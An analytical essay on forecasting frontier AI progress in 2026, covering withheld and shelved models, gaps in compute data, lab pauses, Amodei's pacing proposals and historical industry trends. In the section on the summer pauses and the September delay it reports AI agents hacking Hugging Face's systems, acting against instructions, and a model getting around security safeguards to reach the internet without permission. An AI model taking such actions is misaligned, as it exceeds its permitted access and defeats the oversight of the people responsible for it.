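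In April 2026, Anthropic lengthened the time it holds a model before release. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company announced Claude Mythos Preview with a 244-page description but no commercial release, a first for Anthropic. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a statement quoted in WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview?*, Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available but hoped to let users deploy models of that class eventually. The model was available to members of Project Glasswing, a consortium formed to strengthen existing software, and Google Cloud offered it to selected customers as part of that project. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first model of the same class for general use, less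 than three months after the announcement.

This advance appears in June on a list of publicly available models, but Anthropic had the capability by April at the latest. At 14 points a year, a three-month delay equals 3.5 points of progress. Series that include developers' own results don't have this delay because Anthropic published Mythos Preview's scores immediately. Those scores included 97.6% on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier.

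Even after Fable 5's public release, tests of its hacking ability through the public service could understate what Anthropic had built, because safeguards stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure with it. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in a version called Claude Mythos 5, which it gave to a small group of defenders.

A series of released models omits those that developers shelve. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to United Daily News. Outsiders can't tell from the series whether a missing model was too weak to sell or too risky to release. Shelving a weak model doesn't change a series of record-setting models, because it would not have set a record, but shelving a strong one makes the series understate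 existing capabilities until another released model surpasses it.

Data series for individual companies are more vulnerable to selection bias. According to Epoch AI, Meta's unreleased Llama 4 Behemoth used much more compute than most leading models but did not clearly outperform its rivals. If a company shelves its failures, a series that includes only its released models will understate the size of its shocks.

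Names can also matter when forecasters count by generation. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates its training compute at perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 15 times GPT-4's. If OpenAI had called this model GPT-5, the increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would have been fifteenfold instead of about threefold, with the same models.

### The August 2026 audit

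These comparisons rely on compute estimates that developers increasingly do not publish. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) began as an attempt to build a forecast from public data but became an audit of that data. It covers 62 AI systems, 27 closed and 35 open-weight, using evidence available by 12 August 2026. Training compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026.

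All 35 open-weight systems had a compute estimate, but the 26 systems with a METR time horizon were all closed. Only seven systems had both figures and could be used to estimate how capability depends on compute. These seven come from a short period, and a line fitted to them could not separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms.

Costa chose the systems in his sample partly for the records his planned analysis needed, and a different selection would give different proportions. The exact count matters less than the pattern, which is that compute figures are missing because certain companies chose not to disclose them. Costa warns against treating such gaps as random. If the laboratories that stop publishing are also the ones whose runs are growing fastest, or slowest, the growth rate estimated from public figures will drift away from the real one, and the error will not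 be detectable from the remaining data.

Measurement is also concentrated, with 52 of the audit's 71 substantive results coming from METR's programme. Costa computes a Herfindahl index of 0.542 for the sources, equivalent to having 1.85 equally sized sources. Even if METR's tests are excellent, its results share tasks and methods, so they can share errors.

METR can change the slope of the trend by revising its time-horizon test. Seven systems had results on both the first version and version 1.1, which replaced it. Costa found that a doubling on the old scale corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 2.6. If that relation held across the whole range, a series that doubled every seven months under the old test would double every 5.8 months under the new one, with the same models and release dates.

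## When the decision-makers act together

If the laboratories slowed down together, AI capabilities would grow more slowly, and competition could not offset the slowdown. This differs from a revision to METR's test, which can bend the measured capability curve even when no laboratory changes its work. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training, leaders of both companies called for limits on the pace of AI, and Anthropic postponed its next large run. If decisions like these are closely correlated, five laboratories count as little more than one independent decision-maker.

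### Why a small group can slow down together

Suppose a slowdown needs every developer's consent, and each developer independently has an 80% chance of giving it. Five developers would all consent about 33% of the time, and 30 would all consent about once in 800 tries. In practice, a developer is more willing to slow down if it expects its rivals to do the same, so the decisions aren't independent. This gives small groups a further advantage, because a chief executive can sound out four rivals more easily than 29.

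A small group is also easier to monitor. Five developers make 10 pairs and thirty make 435. Monitoring matters because a laboratory could gain by carrying on in secret. Say that cheating is worth *b* a month, that the others find out after *m* months and go back to work, and that the cheat valued the rest of the slowdown at *V*. The laboratory keeps its word if

*bm* < *V*

Among a thousand developers, one cheat might not end the slowdown, so it would risk little by cheating. Among five it probably would.

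But *m* may be long even in a small group. Laboratories can study each other's releases within hours, but they can't see each other's training runs. OpenAI complained in November that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

A regulator could order companies to slow down instead of relying on their promises. The leading companies are nearly all American, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already make them do so with almost no preparation. The government could not do the same to developers in China.

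### Imitation, finance, agreement and law

Laboratories can move together because one copies another, and Amodei counts on this. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he finds that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. Copying spreads practices that help a company hire or sell. But a slowdown helps the companies that don't copy it, so copying is unlikely to stop a record series for long.

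If investors lost faith in AI, every company that relied on them would have to cut back at about the same time, even if none of them intended to act together. Anthropic's exposure is large. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an analysis of the company's filing for a public share sale, the blogger TheZvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years. About $111 billion is due to Google and $110 billion to Amazon. Both also own shares in Anthropic, so a crisis at any of the three would affect the other two.

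Even so, it would probably take a long slump, rather than a brief panic, to stop the record from advancing. Anthropic held over $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, and Google can pay for training from its other businesses. The contracts also discourage a voluntary pause, because Anthropic must pay most of these bills whether or not it uses the chips, though it can use spare chips for customers or safety research.

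An explicit agreement could stop the record from advancing if it included every developer near the frontier. But American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. He didn't name antitrust law, but it is the most likely obstacle. Companies could probably defend an agreement to share safety tests more easily than an agreement to postpone large training runs until spring.

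A law removes both the antitrust problem and the domestic holdout, but developers abroad could still advance the record. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which would limit the delay to about a year. The delay could be longer if a domestic slowdown also held China back, as the AI Futures Project expects, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced methods to steal.

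### The summer pauses

During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* identifies the model as GPT-6 Astra and says OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-September. The claim about the hold looks out of date, because OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had restarted the run on 28 August.

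Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the end of August, saying it had stopped training on unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. The company later gave investors a narrower description, which means both pauses were partial. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, it had paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practise, and suspended some cybersecurity evaluations.

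That summer, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan counts more than 1,100 signatories, and TheZvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter within hours.

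Nolan writes that some people in the industry credited the letter with the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator on X, called the pauses a possible success story for the letter. The accidents explain the pauses at least as well. Both companies' agents had taken real-world actions against instructions, and both companies traced the problem partly to their reinforcement-learning environments. Laboratories that train models in similar ways can expect similar failures, and they may react alike without copying each other. Forecasters would call this a common shock, and it would recur even if the companies stopped talking to one another.

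### From the September essay to the November delay

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for it: AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and he feared that a more capable swarm with the same faults as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then seek an agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

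Amodei added that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His proposal therefore differs from the 2023 open letter, whose signatories wanted laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. He did not sign that letter, and he still thinks a slowdown made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

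Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk backed the call, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. OpenAI clearly imitated the commitment to admit evaluators, but none of the three men announced a slower training schedule in reply.

The governments that could have imposed a slowdown refused. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that President Trump rejected one because "whoever wins AI wins". China rejected it just as firmly, and the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to curb Chinese AI and protect an American monopoly. The White House did accept some oversight. Amodei notes that its Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with six technology companies, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators,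 and he welcomed its plan for an incident hotline with China.

OpenAI then stopped again, this time because of an accident. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company delayed training its most capable models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. OpenAI says it paused both training and evaluation, at a "real competitive cost". It is unclear how long the pause lasted. A commenter on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, thought OpenAI had lost about as much time as Anthropic did in its later delay, which would be around six weeks, but gave no source.

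Model releases continued throughout. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release models.

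Google is the clearest counter-example. It released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on a coding index by Google's own account. Freedom Bunker mostly republishes commentary, so its count deserves some caution. The releases are also weak evidence of current training, since Google must have trained these models earlier. But substitution requires a rival that keeps releasing models, as Google did, and the employees' letter had signatories at Google too.

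On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model that month, as it had planned. The run would start in January at the earliest, six weeks late or more. He wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) and to improve its *alignment*, or how closely its behaviour matches what its developers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

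Anthropic took other measures along with the delay. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff into safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement-learning, pretraining and inference teams, and was moving more than a hundred others. Smaller internal research projects continued. Anthropic also held back general release of some new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. As an experiment, it adopted a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During the wait, its researchers may use the model for safety and security work but not to make future models more capable.

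OpenAI published its own statement later that day, under the names of Altman and its president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. Under their proposal, developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* adds that the company wanted shared standards partly to keep cautious laboratories from falling behind.

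OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and it promised to publish its own figures. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare across laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. By the end of November, neither the agreement OpenAI favoured nor the law Anthropic favoured existed.

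### Checking the delay against the S-1

In the S-1 it filed on 26 October, five weeks before the essay, Anthropic told investors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining of a new frontier base model "for more than a month". This is probably the same delay, since six weeks is more than a month and both accounts concern the next large model. NDTV's statement that the company "paused training" is misleading, because the run was planned for November and had not begun when Anthropic filed.

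According to reports on the S-1, the delay is meant to protect the weights and other intellectual property from theft. Amodei gave alignment as a second main reason. Anthropic may have broadened its plans in between, or it may have told investors only the reason that sounded most like ordinary business.

The length of the delay is also imprecise. It is 13 weeks if the start moves from 1 November to 31 January, but six if it moves from 20 November to 1 January. Amodei's "at least six weeks" is consistent with that whole range.

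No outsider can settle this, because measuring the delay requires a date that is still in the future and the original planned date, which only Anthropic knows. Tech Trenches makes this objection. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post makes a more specific one, that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and now need its chips for their later training, in which case the pause would be part of a normal cycle.

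Some evidence supports Anthropic's claim that it slowed some work. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, which persuades even Tech Trenches that something changed. Another commenter thought that an employee would expose a sham. The staff transfers are also costly and would be hard to fake. But a forecaster who needs the number of weeks still has to rely on Anthropic's statement alone.

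Embedded evaluators could eventually supply an independent check. In his commentary on the November essay, TheZvi finds that the laboratories have let evaluators in but have not given them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. For the 14-day wait, Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and Tech Trenches notes that Amodei mentions nobody who would verify the wait. Amodei's general view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" supports this criticism.

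The November delay shows that Anthropic would slow down on its own, at least for six weeks. TheZvi had concluded from the S-1 that it would not, apart from admitting evaluators. ABC News reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, but index funds had to buy the stock at the close because the index provider MSCI was adding it, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay.

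### Proposals for a legal speed limit

Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using one internally, submit to testing by the government or licensed third parties, and admit embedded evaluators. Officials could block a model whose safeguards did not match its capabilities. The fifth principle is a speed limit on *recursive self-improvement*, the use of AI models to build better AI models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

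The wait does not stop research, which continues with older models and human effort. If research runs at a fraction *f* of its normal speed while the newest model is off limits, a wait of *w* days costs

(1 − *f*)*w* days

for each new model, provided that new models arrive further apart than the wait. METR's review of Anthropic gives a rough idea of *f*. From 12 August to 29 October METR examined the company from inside, and it estimated that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Without that part, progress would run at 1.2 times the earlier rate instead of 2, so *f* would be 0.6. The true value is probably higher, because researchers would lose only the newest model. At 0.6, a 14-day wait costs five or six days per model and a 90-day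 wait costs 36. If AI someday did all the research and older models were of little use, *f* would approach zero and the whole wait would count.

The AI Futures Project has suggested stronger rules. The simplest is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. A milder version would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. The group also suggests allowing AI research to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. Its preferred long-run system would cap the risk that each company may impose, at around 1% a month in one worked example. Independent assessors would first have to learn to measure that risk.

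Each of these rules would apply to all American developers at once. Because one vote or signature could shift every laboratory's schedule, the frontier is harder to forecast before a law exists and easier afterward. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, considers this concentration dangerous. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow will protect those companies from newcomers.

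Anthropic's lobbying makes it harder to predict what such a law would contain. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches' summary, the draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, whereas Amodei wrote in November that federal law should mainly set a minimum. By then, an Anthropic policy lead had promised to revise the language on state rules. Amodei named no bill, sponsor or committee for the speed limit.

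Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports growing calls for restrictions. But Trump will still be president when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and he could veto a bill.

### Effects on measured progress

The summer pauses had no visible effect on measures of general capability. GPT-6 Astra, released in September after OpenAI's two-week pause, scored close to trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But two weeks of progress is only about half a point on that index, which is too little to detect. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't rule out an effect either, because it compares one year with the next and the pause lasted only a few weeks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

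The delayed run cannot affect published series for some time. If pretraining starts on 1 January 2027 and takes as long as Epoch AI estimates it took for GPT-4.5, it will end between the start of April and the middle of June, and later training will follow. Anthropic's hold on general releases could affect those series sooner.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay dangerous or very advanced capabilities. The last column of the table converts these delays into index points at the recent rate of 14 a year.

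| Measure | Median estimated delay | Equivalent index points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | about 0.1 |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2–4 weeks | 0.5–1.1 |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | 2–5 months | 2.3–5.8 |

In the two lower rows, the shorter delay is to the full automation of AI research and the longer one to the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. The bottom row generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If AI speeds up its own development as much as his group expects, each month of delay will correspond to more points than it does now.

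In the model, postponing a run by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, presumably because research continues in the meantime and the run starts with a better recipe and more chips. Lifland thinks the model understates the delay slightly. Even a full six-week delay would amount to 1.6 points on the index. Record models have been up to 2.2 points off the trend line without any announced slowdown, so a forecaster could not tell from the index alone whether Anthropic had kept its promise.

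Only the legal waiting period would be long enough to stand out, and only near the upper end of its range. Lifland welcomes it but wants a longer one. His group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China, because it thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years and the American lead is far shorter than that. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would then delay those capabilities by only 84 days, even if research stopped completely during each one.

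## Whether concentrated industries have rougher curves

AI's history is too short to show whether trends are less reliable when few people make the decisions. Older industries have longer records, and in some of them the number of decision-makers changed over time. If premises 1 and 3 are right, curves should be rougher where fewer people decide. The four industries in the table only partly fit that pattern.

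| Series | Who decides | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a leading chip | About two dozen manufacturers, later three | Smooth for five decades |
| Cost of sequencing a genome | One main machine supplier for most of the record | Smooth until 2007, then a steep fall, a plateau and a sudden drop |
| Price of solar modules | Many buyers and makers, but few silicon suppliers | Mostly smooth, with a pause in the 2000s |
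| Price of memory chips | About twenty manufacturers, later three | Rough throughout |

### Moore's law and planned trends

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten more years. In 1975 he changed the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had 2,300 transistors. Doubling that number every two years gives about 218 billion for 2024, when Nvidia announced its Blackwell processor with 208 billion. A stricter count would include only one of the two pieces of silicon in Blackwell's package, which would put the industry about two years behind schedule, still a small error after 53 years.

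In the early 2000s, about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips. After GlobalFoundries stopped competing in 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were left. The curve did not become visibly rougher as the others dropped out.

One reason is that the industry planned it. In the early 1990s American chip companies began to publish a shared roadmap, which later became international. It set out, year by year, the feature sizes, materials and equipment needed to stay on the trend, and it listed the problems that nobody had yet solved. A manufacturer can't shrink its transistors without new lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment, and a toolmaker doesn't want to finish a machine two years before anyone can use it. The roadmap gave all of them the same date. A company that planned for a slower pace expected to lose to rivals that kept up, and one that wanted to go faster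 could not buy the tools. In terms of the earlier formula, the plan lowered σ, the typical size of each company's departure from the trend, and left *N* unchanged.

This is a counterexample to the argument's unstated premise that nothing else smooths a series when few people decide. But a shared plan works only as long as the participants can carry it out. Intel planned to sell chips from its 10-nanometre process in about 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019, so an extrapolation of Intel's own products would have been off by about three years. The error was smaller for the industry's most advanced chips, because TSMC had comparable ones in volume production in 2018. Other limits stopped every manufacturer at once. Processor clock speeds had also risen exponentially for decades, but they levelled off across the industry in the mid-2000s because faster chips ran too hot, and having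 more manufacturers would not have prevented this.

Nvidia's product schedule is the nearest present-day parallel. The company used to release a new data-centre design about every two years. In 2024 it promised one every year, and in March 2025 it announced products for each year up to 2028. TSMC, the memory makers and the builders of data centres can plan around those dates, much as toolmakers planned around the roadmap. But Nvidia alone writes this schedule and can change it. In 2024 it had to alter the masks that print Blackwell's circuits because too many of the chips were defective, and production increased later than planned. A launch date also doesn't specify how many chips Nvidia will deliver or how much better they will be.

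The laboratories have no common plan for the size or timing of training runs. A legal waiting period like the one Amodei proposed might serve as one, since every developer would then know the earliest date its rivals could use a new model for research.

### The cost of sequencing a genome

Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome at the centres it funds. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, by Wetterstrand and LoTempio, shows that cost falling from $95 million in September 2001 to $562 in May 2022. NHGRI draws a hypothetical Moore's law line beside its own curve, and for the first six years the two would have been hard to tell apart.

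| Period | Machines behind the figures | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | ABI capillary machines | 19.5 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | Roche 454, ABI SOLiD and Illumina | 4.9 months |
| April 2012 to April 2015 | Almost entirely Illumina | 74 months |
| April to July 2015 | Illumina HiSeq X Ten introduced | Threefold drop in one quarter |
| October 2015 to early 2022 | Illumina | 52 to 69 months, depending on the last month used |

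Extrapolation failed here in both directions, each time by a factor of more than 150. In October 2007, a forecaster who extended the trend since 2001 would have expected sequencing a genome to cost about $1.3 million four years later. It actually cost $7,743. A forecaster who then extended the trend of those four years would have expected a cost of about $20 by April 2015, when it was $4,211.

Concentration is one possible explanation. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, tried to stop Illumina from buying a smaller rival, PacBio. The FTC's *Complaint* alleged that Illumina had held over 80% of the American market for modern sequencing machines since at least 2013 and over 90% since 2015. A 90% share means an *H* of at least 0.81, or no more than about 1.2 effective suppliers. The complaint gives only one side's case, but the companies abandoned the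 merger in January 2020, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio also write that Illumina's machines quickly came to dominate production. NHGRI had stopped collecting figures for the 454 and SOLiD machines by the start of 2013.

The timing fits quite well, since costs fell fastest when three types of new machine were competing and levelled off as Illumina took over. Grant's *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* reports that the cost of a genome rose 12% between April and October 2012. The plateau ended with one product, the HiSeq X Ten, which used largely the same chemistry as its predecessors but ran many instruments in parallel. The cost of a genome fell from $4,211 to $1,363 within three months. NHGRI's figures include what the centres pay for instruments and chemicals, so they reflect Illumina's prices as well as its technology. When Illumina unveiled cheaper machines in September 2022, a geneticist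 quoted in Axios' *There's a new competition for faster, cheaper DNA sequencing* (2022) called it the company's response to competition.

The years before 2008 count against this account. All of NHGRI's figures for that period come from one company's capillary machines, but the cost stayed within about a year of a straight line. There was a single supplier both when the trend was steady in 2005 and when it plateaued in 2013. The sequencing method changed in 2008, and that might have caused an equally sharp break even if twenty companies had been selling machines. The plateau may also have occurred because the new method's easy improvements had run out.

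Part of the 2008 break comes from how NHGRI measured sequencing costs. NHGRI's *Cost Categories* explains that the series switches from the old capillary machines to new ones in January 2008. The new machines read shorter pieces of DNA, so a laboratory has to cover the genome more times to piece it together. NHGRI assumed six passes for the capillary machines, ten for the 454, and thirty for Illumina and SOLiD. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million raw letters of DNA fell 26-fold, while the cost of a genome fell only fivefold. The new machines had begun to appear in the mid-2000s, so a series that included them gradually would have shown an earlier and gentler break.

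The curve also reflected few customers. From 2008 to 2015 NHGRI funded just three sequencing centres, so one centre's change of equipment could noticeably move the average. Later figures need some care, because the chapter lists a cost of $4,046 per genome for May 2016, but its cost per million letters implies about $1,200.

### Solar modules and memory chips

Solar modules are the usual example of a smooth curve in an industry with many decision-makers. Their price has fallen from about $100 a watt in the mid-1970s to well under $1, dropping by roughly a fifth each time cumulative production doubled.

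From about 2004 to 2008 the price of solar modules stopped falling, although installations kept growing. Solar cells need very pure silicon, and at that time about seven companies made nearly all of it, mostly for chip manufacturers. They had built too little capacity for the new demand, and the spot price of purified silicon rose more than tenfold, to over $400 a kilogram in 2008. New plants then opened, silicon became cheap again, and by about 2012 module prices had returned to the old line. A forecast made in 2003 would therefore have been wrong for 2008 but about right for 2012. The one long pause in this otherwise smooth curve began at the stage where few companies made the decisions, as the formula for bottlenecks would predict.

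Solar power has millions of buyers, but many of them depended on a few governments' subsidies, so they were less independent than their number suggests. Spain accounted for about two-fifths of the world's new solar capacity in 2008. Its government then capped the subsidy, and Spain installed almost nothing in 2009. World installations still grew that year, mainly because Germany's roughly doubled as modules became cheaper, which made up for the lost Spanish demand.

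Memory chips allow a better comparison, because the product stayed much the same while the number of manufacturers shrank. About twenty companies made DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in the 1980s and 1990s. Successive slumps drove most of them out. The last large manufacturers to fail were Qimonda, which became insolvent in 2009, and Elpida, which went bankrupt in 2012. Micron bought Elpida the following year. Since then Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have made nearly all DRAM.

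If the manufacturers' surprises were independent, the volatility formula would predict a much rougher market afterwards. Going from ten equal companies to three raises √*H* from 32% to 58%, an increase of about 80%. If the surprises had a correlation of 0.8, the same change would raise volatility by only 3%.

Prices were volatile both before and after the industry consolidated. They collapsed in 1985, 1996 and 2001, when there were many manufacturers or at least a fair number. With only three manufacturers, prices slumped in 2019 and again in 2022 and 2023, with a boom in between and a shortage in 2026. The industry's revenue fell by about 60% in 2001 and by a little under 40% in each of 2019 and 2023. These three slumps are too few to establish that concentration made the cycle milder, but they show no sign that the cycle became 80% worse.

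A high correlation would explain this. In a shortage, every manufacturer sees the same high price and decides to build. The factories take about two years, and they all open when the market no longer needs them. Twenty companies can make that mistake as easily as three. From 1999 to 2002 several of them also fixed prices together, as Samsung, Hynix and Infineon admitted in American courts. Common shocks have mattered more in this industry than the number of companies, which makes it less likely that new entrants would steady the supply of memory for AI.

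### Sudden jumps in 38 technological trends

These four industries are famous, and someone looking for a particular answer could easily pick four others. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, collected a larger set, which Grace (2020) reports on in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The set covers 37 trends by one of her counts and 38 by another.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the group chose them. It gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, from questions on Facebook and Quora, from a bounty, and from image searches for graphs with sudden steps. It then looked for measures that such an advance should have affected and kept those with usable data. The group measured a jump in years of earlier progress. If a series had been growing by *r* a year and moved from *x*₀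 at time *t*₀ to *x*₁ at time *t*₁, the size of the jump is

(*x*₁ − *x*₀)/*r* − (*t*₁ − *t*₀)

Suppose a quantity was rising by two units a year, then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump is 95 years. For exponential trends, the same calculation uses logarithms. AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly departed from an established trend.

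The answer depends heavily on the choice of *r*. The threefold drop in sequencing costs in 2015 was a jump of almost ten years at the slow pace of the preceding three years, and about a year and a half at the average pace since 2001. Grace found a more extreme case in the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that accelerated the way the size of warships had.

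AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* found large, robust jumps in 32% of the trends it studied and a jump of some kind in 53%. Ten events caused the large, robust jumps. In an average year, a trend had about a one in a thousand chance of such a jump, but these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The 32% and 53% figures aren't representative of trends in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that it thought might contain jumps. It offers the result as a loose upper bound.

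Going by Grace's descriptions, nine of the ten events were single organised projects: a pyramid, the *Great Eastern*, two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun, the first intercontinental missile, the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. The tenth was a laboratory's discovery of a superconductor that worked at much higher temperatures than earlier ones.

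That count is weaker evidence for the argument about AI than it seems, because most of these series track records, and a single project can set a record whether the step is large or small. Nine ships or bridges that broke records by ordinary margins would also have been nine single projects.

A more useful question is whether somebody else would soon have made the same jump. In three cases, somebody probably would have. Several crews were preparing to fly the Atlantic in 1919 for the same newspaper prize, the United States first launched an intercontinental missile in the same year as the Soviet Union, and researchers were finding one new superconductor after another. Rivals are harder to find for the other seven. Nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years, and it seems to have been built because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good.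 One businessman, Cyrus Field, appears to have led all five attempts to lay the telegraph cable, and Grace thinks his persistence may have brought it forward by years.

Several trends with few decision-makers had no robust jump. Only a handful of laboratories can build a record-setting particle accelerator, and each accelerator is a huge single project, yet accelerator performance rose fairly smoothly. The total capacity of the cables under the Atlantic did too. The jumps for the Atlantic flight and the missile can be explained without the number of decision-makers. Aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not cross the ocean, so none of that progress counted towards the transatlantic record until their range passed about 1,600 miles. Anyone who had followed the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the missile's jump.

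The kind of quantity seems to matter more. Grace separates features of individual products, such as the size of a ship or the firing rate of a gun, from everything else. Counting the less robust jumps, the 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Trends in the size of objects averaged more than five. A customer with enough money can order a bigger ship, but not a superconductor that works at a higher temperature. Training compute can also be bought directly, while higher test scores can't. GPT-5 fits this pattern, with compute far off its trend and capability close to it.

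None of AI's own surprises would meet this study's ten-year threshold for a jump. Even AlphaGo Zero was only about 19 months ahead of OpenAI's 2018 trend line. A series growing fivefold a year would have to jump by a factor of almost ten million to get ten years ahead of its trend, so a fast-growing series can hardly ever meet the threshold, however rough it looks. Grace's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had no substantial jumps either.

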